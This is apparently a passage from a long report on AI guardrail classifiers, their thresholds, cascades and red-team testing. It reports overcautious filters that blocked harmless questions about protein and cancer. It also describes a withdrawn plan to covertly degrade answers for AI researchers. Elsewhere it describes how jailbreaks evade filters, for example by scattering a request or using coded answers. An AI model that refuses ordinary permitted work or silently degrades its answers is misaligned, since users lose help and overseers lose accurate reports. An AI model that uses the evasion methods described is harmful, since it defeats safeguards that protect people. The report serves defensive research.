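Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 more than quadruples precision, but the filter misses 30 violations instead of 5. If a person has to read every flag, the drop from 1,095 flags to 170 may justify the extra misses. If a flag only sends the user to a weaker model, low precision is more acceptable.

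A flag with 9% precision is still very informative, because it raises the chance that an exchange is a violation from 0.01% to 9%. That justifies a closer look, but it would be a poor reason to close someone's account.

### Measuring recall and false alarms on different data

To reach a target such as the 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat that Cunningham and colleagues used, a developer scores every conversation in the collection and sets the threshold so that only one in 1,000 exceeds it. The developer then runs recorded attacks through the classifier to measure recall at that threshold.

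When violations are very rare in ordinary conversations, the share of those conversations that a classifier flags is a fair estimate of its false-positive rate, so nobody has to label them first. For example, if the classifier flagged one conversation in 1,000, and one in 10,000 broke the policy, nine tenths of the flags would be false alarms even if it caught every violation.

The sample has to be large, though. If 10 of 10,000 conversations are flagged, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100 flags in 100,000 conversations, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

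The data used to set the threshold has to resemble the product's own traffic. Three Anthropic systems with thresholds set on WildChat refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, below the 0.1% target. A product for chemists could easily exceed that target.

A red-team test set can't be used to estimate the false-positive rate in ordinary use. Its harmless items are mostly failed attacks, refusals and deliberate near-misses, which are much harder to classify than ordinary requests. A classifier may flag 10% of them and almost nothing in ordinary use. Precision measured on such a set is also misleading, because violations are far more common in it than in ordinary use. If nearly half of the items were violations, as in Meta's Llama Guard data, the classifier with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99.9%, compared with 9% in the million exchanges.

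Live traffic is nearly useless for measuring recall. In the same example, the classifier misses five violations among almost a million unflagged exchanges, so a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 of them to find one. Developers therefore estimate recall from known attacks, and recall may be lower against new ones.

Cunningham and colleagues reversed the procedure for the first stage of their two-stage system, or cascade. They chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red teaming and accepted the resulting false alarms. About 10% of traffic went to the second classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing power, but the user still gets an answer if the second classifier clears the exchange.

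An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. If biologists account for 1% of a chatbot's traffic and all the false alarms fall on them, an overall rate of 0.1% means that the filter wrongly blocks one in ten of their requests and none of anyone else's.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic can widen or narrow the safety margin on its cybersecurity classifiers, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic explains that a request to Fable 5 has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless.

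The margin catches some harmful requests that look almost innocent, and Anthropic also expects it to limit the harm from small jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unblock one narrow behaviour. If the threshold lies well inside harmless territory, such a jailbreak may only reach requests that were unlikely to do damage anyway. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor in this sense. It had an interest in that conclusion, because the government had just lifted export controls prompted by one of them. But Anthropic also found that weaker models could do the same work, which supports its view of that jailbreak.

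A margin makes mistakes harder to count. If the filter blocks a network administrator's scan of public systems, it has stopped a legitimate request, but the threshold is working as Anthropic intended. Anthropic regards any block of clearly benign work, such as debugging, as a likely false positive.

### Complaints about over-blocking

Users ran into the filters as soon as Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist asked the model "What is protein?" the next day and the system switched him to a weaker one. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report about a refusal to help edit the résumé of an application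 security architect. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals.

These anecdotes show that the filter blocked plainly harmless requests, but not how often. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a product that handles a million requests a day would wrongly block about 1,000 of them daily, and each could prompt a complaint. The one firmer figure comes from *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, which reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. Few users ask such questions, so this is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, but it suggests how much the filter got in the way of experts.

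Anthropic had expected complaints about its near-total block on biology. It judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere, with potentially catastrophic results. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had needed to be "overly conservative" to release the model safely, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026).

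In terms of the cost rule, Anthropic was arguing that M is enormous. That is reasonable for requests about growing pathogens. It is a much weaker reason to block a question about protein, because the chance of harm is close to zero and even a very low threshold should let the question through. Protein questions were blocked because the rule on biology was too broad. Training a classifier to flag nearly all biology does little to make it score toxins above proteins, so raising the threshold would have released whichever biology requests happened to score lowest. That is presumably why the August fix required a rewritten policy and new training data.

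Anthropic also lowered A, the harm from a false alarm, by having a weaker model answer most of the blocked requests. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of benchmarks when testers counted the weaker model's answers in place of the refused ones. Its standing dropped significantly when they scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Anthropic provides no substitute answer for attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which it blocks outright on Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2.

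### Safeguards that users could not see

The angriest reaction was to a filter Anthropic had planned for Fable 5. The filter would make the model less effective, without the user being told, when someone seemed to be using it to develop frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed the plan in the model's system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". Other critics worried that it would spoil academic benchmarking and AI research in the public interest.

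Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, a day after the launch. In its explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The company called this the wrong tradeoff and apologized.

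The technical part of the explanation makes sense. An attacker who sees a block learns that the request scored above the threshold, and can gradually find the threshold by rewording the request. The developer then needs a wide margin between the threshold and the requests that really matter. An attacker who can't see blocks learns more slowly, so the developer can set the threshold closer to those requests and block fewer harmless ones.

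But a hidden filter's mistakes are also harder to notice. Biologists who saw Fable 5 switch models complained within a day, and Anthropic could act on their reports. A researcher who unknowingly received a degraded answer would have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at the task, and might have published that as a benchmark result. Outsiders would also have had no practical way to check whether false positives were rare. A low false-positive rate helps users less if each false positive does more damage and nobody can report it.

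Under the revised policy, users can see when the system hands a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers who use the model through Anthropic's API receive a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### Different thresholds for different harms

Since M and A vary from one harm to another, a single threshold would be too strict for some categories and too lax for others. Some misses are acceptable when filtering insults in a game, because each does limited harm and players can report them, but a missed violation involving biological weapons could do far more harm and might go unreported.

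The choice of threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. When ChatGPT warns a user for trying to find child sexual abuse material, OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Only repeated violations may lead to account closure or a report to the authorities, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Because a first false alarm does not close the account, the threshold can be lower than in a system where it would.

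### Precision on live traffic in OpenAI's image classifier

On the same day in November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier for abuse material, free to vetted organizations. Platforms already recognize known images by comparing digital fingerprints, and the classifier estimates whether a new image is abusive. Unlike the chatbot filters, it judges images that people upload to many services, and trained reviewers must review what it flags.

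With the classifier, OpenAI published a model card, a document on a model's training, test results and limitations. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI explains in the card why precision on a held-out test set can look very different on real traffic. Suppose an image classifier has 85% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. By the precision formula, 99% of its flags are correct on a test set that is half abuse material, but fewer than 1% are correct on a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive. Anyone who planned a review team around the 99% figure would give it an impossible workload, and the work can also harm reviewers' mental health.

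OpenAI therefore also evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new version would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If 52 flags now contain as many real cases as 100 did before, precision has risen by a factor of 1.9, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Moving a threshold could not have achieved this, since recall hardly changed. However, precision could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%, so the workload is still unknown.

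Three early partners reported results that can't be compared directly because they measure different things. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is precision at a high threshold on one company's traffic. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a figure that also depends on the company's rules for banning people. SafetyKit reported 90% recall on drawings and animations that sexualize children. Another platform can't predict its own precision from these figures. It would have to run the classifier on its own uploads, have reviewers check a sample of the flags, and then choose a threshold that produces no more flags than its team can review.

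A single threshold can also protect some children better than others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for Black children was therefore roughly two and a half to four times as high. Lowering the threshold would find more abuse in every group, but it would also add false flags and might not close the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They also credit the company for publishing the figures, because other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards and nobody outside can tell whether their tools do any better.

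## Running the classifier alongside other safeguards

Most products run several checks, so a request may have to get past a pattern filter, two classifiers and the guarded model's own training before the user gets an answer. How much the extra checks help depends on where each one runs and whether they all make the same mistakes.

### Where a filter can sit

| Position | What the filter reads | What it can miss |
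|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt, before the guarded model starts | A harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt |
| Output | The response alone | An answer that looks harmless without the question |
| Exchange | The prompt, then the response together with it | Actions that an agent takes before it answers |
| Tool call | An action that an agent proposes, before it runs | Harmful text that involves no action |

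Cunningham and colleagues replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier because attackers had exploited the fact that the prompt and response were judged separately. Some attackers scattered a request through harmless material so that the prompt looked innocent. Others got the guarded model to answer in coded language so that the response looked innocent. The exchange classifier first reads the prompt alone, then checks the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the guarded model writes. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as before. The filter used about 50% more compute because a larger model had to read every answer.

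A filter that can block adds delay because the system has to wait for its result. Uber checks each request before its customer-facing agents start work, and checks each response before the customer sees it. According to *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), the company wanted each check to take less than 100 milliseconds. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently meet that target, partly because every request had to travel to outside servers.

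Uber therefore hosts a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. Its median response time was 95 milliseconds. In a test on one agent, it approved 99–100% of legitimate requests but also 15% of generic attacks. A related Qwen model approved only 7% of those attacks, but it took 150 milliseconds, which ruled it out under Uber's time limit. It also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (96–99%). The fastest model in the test took 81 milliseconds but wrongly rejected between a third and a half of legitimate requests.

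### What surrounds the classifier

A guardrail classifier usually works with several other safeguards:

- Refusal training teaches the guarded model to decline forbidden requests itself.
- Pattern rules block or remove text in a fixed form, such as a phrase from a well-known attack.
- Personal-data filters look for details such as phone numbers. Patterns can find a card number, but it takes a classifier to notice that a description identifies a particular patient.
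- Prompt-injection detectors look for text that tries to override the system's instructions.
- Scope filters turn away requests unrelated to the product, such as a medical question to a ride-booking assistant.
- Access controls limit who can use a model, or who can use it with fewer filters.
- Offline monitoring looks for misuse in stored conversations.

Access controls can partly replace a classifier. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong filters for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic also runs verification programmes that check whether applicants are security professionals or life-science organizations, instead of inferring from the text of a request whether the user has permission.

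Offline monitoring does not delay the user, so it can use slower models and compare many conversations from one account. Questions that each look harmless may be worrying together. But monitoring finds misuse only after the system has answered, and the developer must keep the conversations. Anthropic stores Fable 5 prompts and outputs for 30 days, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside evaluators withheld proprietary test prompts for that reason.

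### Connecting the checks with NeMo Guardrails

Developers need software to run these checks in order and act on the results, such as NeMo Guardrails, an open-source framework that Nvidia develops with Red Hat. Each check, or "rail", can be any function that makes a yes-or-no decision about a text, from a length limit to a large classifier. A configuration lists which rails to apply and when, and a server can hold several configurations, such as one for each department of a company. The application sends the server a text and gets back "allowed" or "blocked", along with the result of each rail.

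Red Hat demonstrates the framework with three filters for prompt injection. The simplest matches one exact phrase, so changing a single letter defeats it. The second matches a few dozen broader patterns. The third is a 200-million-parameter classifier fine-tuned to detect injection. It takes roughly 90 milliseconds per prompt on a laptop.

| Prompts | Number | Correct with broad patterns | Correct with classifier |
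|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmless | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Obvious attacks | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Subtler attacks | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Harmless but similar to a pattern | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Red Hat warns that 13 prompts are too few to support a conclusion. Eight of them illustrate the weaknesses of patterns, so the pattern filter's score is a poor guide to its error rate in use. The mistakes are still informative. For example, the broad patterns blocked a prompt from someone who wanted to start a laptop in recovery mode, because the wording resembled an attempt to switch a chatbot into another "mode".

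NeMo runs input rails one after another, so Red Hat suggests putting a pattern check first and the classifier second. The pattern check then blocks obvious attacks quickly, and the classifier handles the rest. This works only if the patterns are narrow. If the broad list ran first, it would block the laptop question before it reached the classifier, which had judged that question correctly.

The software connecting the classifier to the rest of the system can also fail. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. They recommend testing the whole path from request to answer as well as the classifier alone.

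### When a second filter helps

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of violations, and the system blocks an item if either filter flags it. A violation gets through only when both miss it. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of violations get through.

Mistakes are rarely independent, because the same disguise may fool both filters. If each filter has miss rate m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

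share that both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the improvement from the second filter. At a correlation of 1, both filters miss the same violations, so the second adds nothing.

If the system blocks an item only when both filters flag it, a violation gets through when either filter misses it.

| Correlation between misses | Missed if either filter can block | Missed if both must flag |
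|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Blocking whatever either of two filters flags can catch more violations, but it can also raise more false alarms. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives limits on the combined error rates that hold however the two filters' mistakes are related. If each filter misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, the pair will miss between 0 and 10% of violations and wrongly flag between 1% and 2% of harmless items. A developer who knows only the separate error rates therefore can't promise that the pair will catch more than the better filter alone.

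Adding a second check can lower a classifier's overall accuracy, as it did in Uber's tests. On the company's own benchmark, a classifier given a list of permitted tasks caught 93.5% of out-of-scope messages and wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate ones. When Pal and colleagues added a list of prohibited content, detection rose slightly, but wrongful blocks rose to 8.2% and overall accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.9%. Used alone, the prohibited list caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of out-of-scope messages, since few of those resemble an attack. The benchmark's labels come from the same permitted list that the filter enforced, which probably inflates the results for that list.

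Filters that share training data are likely to share mistakes. Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and Aegis 2.0 all drew on attacks Anthropic collected from crowdworkers in 2022, so combining them may give less protection than combining three classifiers trained on separate data. Attackers make the problem worse by keeping only the prompts that get past every layer, so the classifiers' misses may be more correlated under a determined attack than on an ordinary test set.

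### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade saves computing power because the costlier classifier reads only what the cheap one finds suspicious. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates, then

average cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Halving the number of escalations would have saved only 0.05, so finding a first stage that needed less compute was the better way to reduce the total.

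The linear probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average compute is about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reported eightfold reduction.

The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals in production by 0.38 percentage points. The table compares the four systems that Anthropic built and tested afterwards. The first row is a newer implementation of the 2025 design, and costs are shown relative to it, with its cost set at 100.

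| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic puts the system's compute overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. That fits the table, because 3.5% of the old 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

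The cascade accounts for only part of the saving. Moving from the single exchange classifier to the two-stage system cut compute by a factor of 5.4, but the newer second-stage classifier alone gave a threefold reduction, partly through more efficient software. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, compared with the 2.3 the formula predicts (1 ÷ 0.43). Rounded inputs may explain some of the difference.

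Anthropic describes the drop in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% improvement, but the newer version of the old design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe was introduced. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it. Such small differences may reflect the traffic, since the systems guarded different models at different times. Anthropic measured the final system over a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which records a filter's outputs without acting on them.

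The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and 0.05% was ultimately flagged, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a flag. The probe's many false alarms matter less than its misses, because an exchange that it doesn't escalate never reaches the second classifier and so can't be caught by the cascade.

### Why a probe and a classifier make a good pair

When the probe escalates an exchange, the second classifier does not simply overrule it. The system combines their logits:

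final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

For example, a probe logit of 2 means an 88% probability of harm, and a classifier logit of −3 means about 5%. Their weighted sum is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. A strongly negative classifier logit can outweigh a positive probe logit, but a mildly negative one may not.

Cunningham and colleagues compared several pairs of safeguards on the recorded attacks they had used to test the probe alone. Every pair refused 0.1% of WildChat. The probe together with the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 let the fewest attacks through, far fewer than either alone. Pairing that classifier with a smaller text classifier helped only modestly, even though the smaller classifier takes much more compute to run than a probe.

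This is probably because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. The researchers ranked the attacks by how suspicious each filter rated them, then compared the rankings. The probe's ranking matched the classifier's less closely than the two text classifiers' rankings matched each other. All three filters were trained on the same data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The text classifiers process the words with their own weights, while the probe uses the guarded model's internal processing of them.

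The researchers chose each pair's weights using the same attacks they tested on, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. This matters little for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights did almost as well. In the test, that pair beat the classifier alone with an estimated hundredth of the compute, but at the 5.5% escalation rate in production, the reduction is closer to 18-fold.

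Ray found a similarly small gain from combining models that all read text. On an agent benchmark, the best of three general-purpose models had an area under the ROC curve of 0.814, and the average of all three had 0.839. Ray did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

OpenAI also uses small classifiers as the first stage of a cascade, where they pick out sensitive content for a larger model to review. These classifiers look for a topic instead of an attack. Cunningham and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation, note that the first tier of GPT-5's biology monitor decides only whether content is related to biology.

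A small model can reliably recognize biology because that is easier than recognizing dangerous biology. The topic also stays the same when the policy changes, so OpenAI can revise the rules for the second tier without retraining the first. But the second tier's workload depends on how much biology people discuss. The share may be small in a general chatbot, whereas nearly every message in a product for biologists would go to the second tier. A probe that detects signs of harm could clear routine biology without sending it to the second tier. The topic filter may also miss a dangerous request that no longer looks like biology, in which case the second tier would never check it.

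### What happens after a flag

A product may respond to flags in different ways for different harms. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes four kinds of classifier on Claude Opus 5.5.

| What the classifier detects | Response |
|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Switch to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology | Switch to Opus 5 |
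| Certain work on developing frontier language models | Switch to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Block |

Switching to a weaker model makes sense when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. The weaker model can still help a student or a nurse, and it gives less help to someone who has got past the filters. This rationale doesn't apply to attempts to extract a model's reasoning, because the attacker wants the reasoning itself and no other model can supply a safe version of it.

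Anthropic chooses the weaker model separately for each domain. According to Anthropic, biology requests to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity filters that pass requests on to Opus 4.8, which is presumably why Anthropic does not use Opus 5 for both domains. Opus 4.8 also has safety systems and may block the request again.

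After a visible switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the filter again, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also read files, search results, stored memory and material from connected services, so a flag can come from text that the user did not write. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

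Developers who build on Anthropic's API have to set up the switch themselves. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that a classifier's block and the model's refusal both appear as a refusal, but a separate field names the classifier responsible for a block, which lets an application tell the two apart.

When a classifier flags an answer midway, the system stops the stream, but if the classifier reacts late, the user may already have read harmful text. Anthropic charges for the tokens written before the stop. To disrupt coordinated attacks, it also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears. These are requests blocked for biology, reasoning extraction and frontier model development, the areas where its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Cybersecurity blocks at that stage are free, so users don't pay for the many harmless requests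 that the filter blocks because of its wide safety margin.

The system can also log a flagged exchange without acting on it immediately, so that a person or a slower model can review it later. This suits filters with low precision, and developers commonly test new classifiers this way. Uber first ran its filter on production traffic without enforcing the verdicts, and Pal and colleagues used the results to add missing legitimate requests to the list of permitted tasks.

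### Filters on an agent's actions

An agent can do harm without writing anything harmful. For example, it might follow an instruction that an attacker hid in an invoice and pay the wrong account. Uber's filters would not stop this, because they check only the customer's request and the final response, and the agent makes the payment between the two.

A filter on tool calls checks each action before it runs. Ray tested Llama Guard 3 in this role. On a curated set of 60 tool calls, it flagged 85% of violations and wrongly flagged 9% of permitted calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle banking, travel, messaging and office work, it flagged 54% of injected instructions and wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate tasks. Ray attributes the weaker result to Llama Guard's categories, which describe harmful content, such as violence or hate, and only partly apply to rules about actions,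 such as forwarding an email.

The AgentDojo figure comes from only 35 injected instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. Llama Guard also received each instruction without the conversation around it. That makes the task harder than it needs to be, since the same instruction may be legitimate when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a web page.

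Ray tested whether general-purpose models could use that context. Each of 123 pairs contained the same action, but in one version the user had asked for it and in the other the instruction came from a tool's output. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and scored the rest equally, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model never distinguished the two versions. A filter on tool calls therefore needs information about where an instruction came from and must be capable enough to use it.

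False alarms are also a bigger problem for agents, because one task may take many actions. If a filter wrongly blocks 10% of permitted calls and its mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that it will wrongly block at least one call in a task with ten permitted calls.

Ray then placed filters inside a working agent and ran it through 949 AgentDojo episodes for each setup.

| Filter on tool calls | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
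|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, threshold 0.7 | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter model, threshold 0.5 | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The 3-billion-parameter filter stopped most attacks because it blocked most calls, whether or not they were part of an attack. No attack in the office tasks succeeded even without a filter, but this filter blocked 85% of calls there and reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%. The other filter disrupted the agent's work less, but its overall effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance. The filters used different thresholds, so the table doesn't fairly compare their underlying models. The agent was also a small model that completed few tasks even without a filter.

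Blocking an action can lead to a successful attack, because the agent may try something else. When Ray reran 389 matched episodes, the 3-billion-parameter filter prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when the filter was running. For the 7-billion-parameter filter, the figures were 29 and 22. Developers cannot detect this effect by scoring recorded tool calls, so they also have to run the agent with the filter on.

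Ordinary code is a better safeguard than a classifier for rules that a program can check exactly. Ray's examples include a daily limit on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. A program can enforce both without error if it has trustworthy data, such as the correct date. Misleading language does not affect these checks, but adding one short misleading phrase to the text raised the miss rates of eight of 11 models by 20 to 60 percentage points. A classifier is still useful for questions that require judgment, such as whether an email contains personal data.

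Even exact code can't enforce every rule well if it can only allow or block actions. For example, a rule might require a confirmation after every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, nobody knows whether the confirmation will come. Allowing the payment risks a violation that the filter can't undo, and blocking it may stop a payment that someone would have confirmed. The system would have to hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, which a filter on single actions can't do.

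### The November 2026 release pause

Anthropic accepted many false alarms with Fable 5 to launch it sooner. By November, it had decided that newer models should wait for better misuse classifiers. The pause on general release that Dario Amodei disclosed on 30 November delayed some launches. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep pace with development.

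Amodei announced a separate delay the same day. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

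CyberScoop reports that Anthropic also restricted the use of one frontier model inside the company while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. The company knows who its employees are and can restrict and monitor their use. It has much less control over who uses a model after general release, so classifiers have to provide more of the protection.

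## Testing the guarded system by red teaming it again

Once a classifier is deployed with other safeguards, its developer must still test how well the whole system resists determined attackers. Recorded attacks test this only partly, because the people who wrote them were usually attacking a different system. Developers therefore also pay people to attack the finished system.

### Why old attacks overstate protection

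An attacker facing a real system can send a prompt, see that a filter blocks it and try something different. A fixed test set leaves out the retry. Researchers call attacks that respond to the defence "adaptive" and those that don't "static".

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences for AI agents against both static and adaptive attacks. The defences that did best on static attacks let few of them through, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the static rate covers 420 cases, while the adaptive rate covers only 40 that the researchers selected as vulnerable.

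*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) cites work in which adaptive attackers beat a range of recent defences more than 90% of the time, although reported attack success rates against the same defences had been near zero on static tests. The review adds that many static tests consist of single messages, and safety training that works for one exchange often fails over a long conversation.

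Human red-teamers still find attacks that automated search misses. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search broke 69% of a selected set of cases, while human red-teamers as a group broke all of them, with a case counted as broken if any participant succeeded. The paper argues that failing to break a defence never proves it robust. A failed attack is stronger evidence when the testers tried harder and knew more. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore reports results only from attackers who know the defence they face, and identifies the one defence it could not test adaptively.

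Static tests are still useful because they are easy to run and repeatable, so a developer can run one after every change. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on them alone can overfit a system to a limited set of test cases. They recommend regular human red teaming as well.

### How a live test works

Anthropic has run several similar live tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. Red-teamers get access to the guarded model and a list of eight or ten questions that ask for things the policy forbids. They look for a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer every question in detail. A language model grades the answers with the rubrics described earlier, and the bounty rises with the number of questions answered.

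The choice of questions strongly affects the result. In the first of these tests, only four reports succeeded in getting an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 did so for the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a real attacker would need answered, since easy ones would make any filter look weak.

The organizers also need to measure effort, because a filter that nobody broke in an afternoon may be broken within a month. Sharma and colleagues estimated hours from usage logs by dividing time into short blocks and counting the blocks in which each person was active. They calibrated the total against hours that participants reported in surveys, and they acknowledge that these self-reports may make the estimate too high.

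Counting attempts avoids that problem, but some attempts take much more effort than others. One person may spend an hour writing a single prompt while another sends a hundred small variations. In the latest test, about 198,000 attempts took an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute.

### The 2025 prototype

For the first test, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to report security flaws). The programme received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics and experienced red-teamers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the test (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

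The programme used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and paid up to $15,000 for a report. Participants knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could also submit once, learn which answers had passed and try again, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

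One report seemed to succeed on all ten because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifier, which is fair when judging the classifier alone, but a user of the system would still have received the text.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Its developers had put robustness first and acknowledge that this rate was impractically high. A filter that refuses so much will block many attacks too, so the test showed that a filter could resist universal jailbreaks, but it did not show that a usable filter could do so.

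Willison objected to the goal, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap, and by that standard the nine reports with answers to more than six questions showed serious failures.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who gets stuck at one of them may fail altogether. They offer a simplified model, only as an illustration, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of getting a partial one. If a process had ten steps and every step needed a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source. Someone who could look up the missing steps in a textbook would have much better odds.

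They also replayed a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against different versions of the system.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | 16% |
| Model with safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model with no safety training gave a sufficiently detailed forbidden answer to only 16% of the prompts, which the researchers attributed to participants rewording the questions. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 14% to 0.5%.

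### The public demonstration

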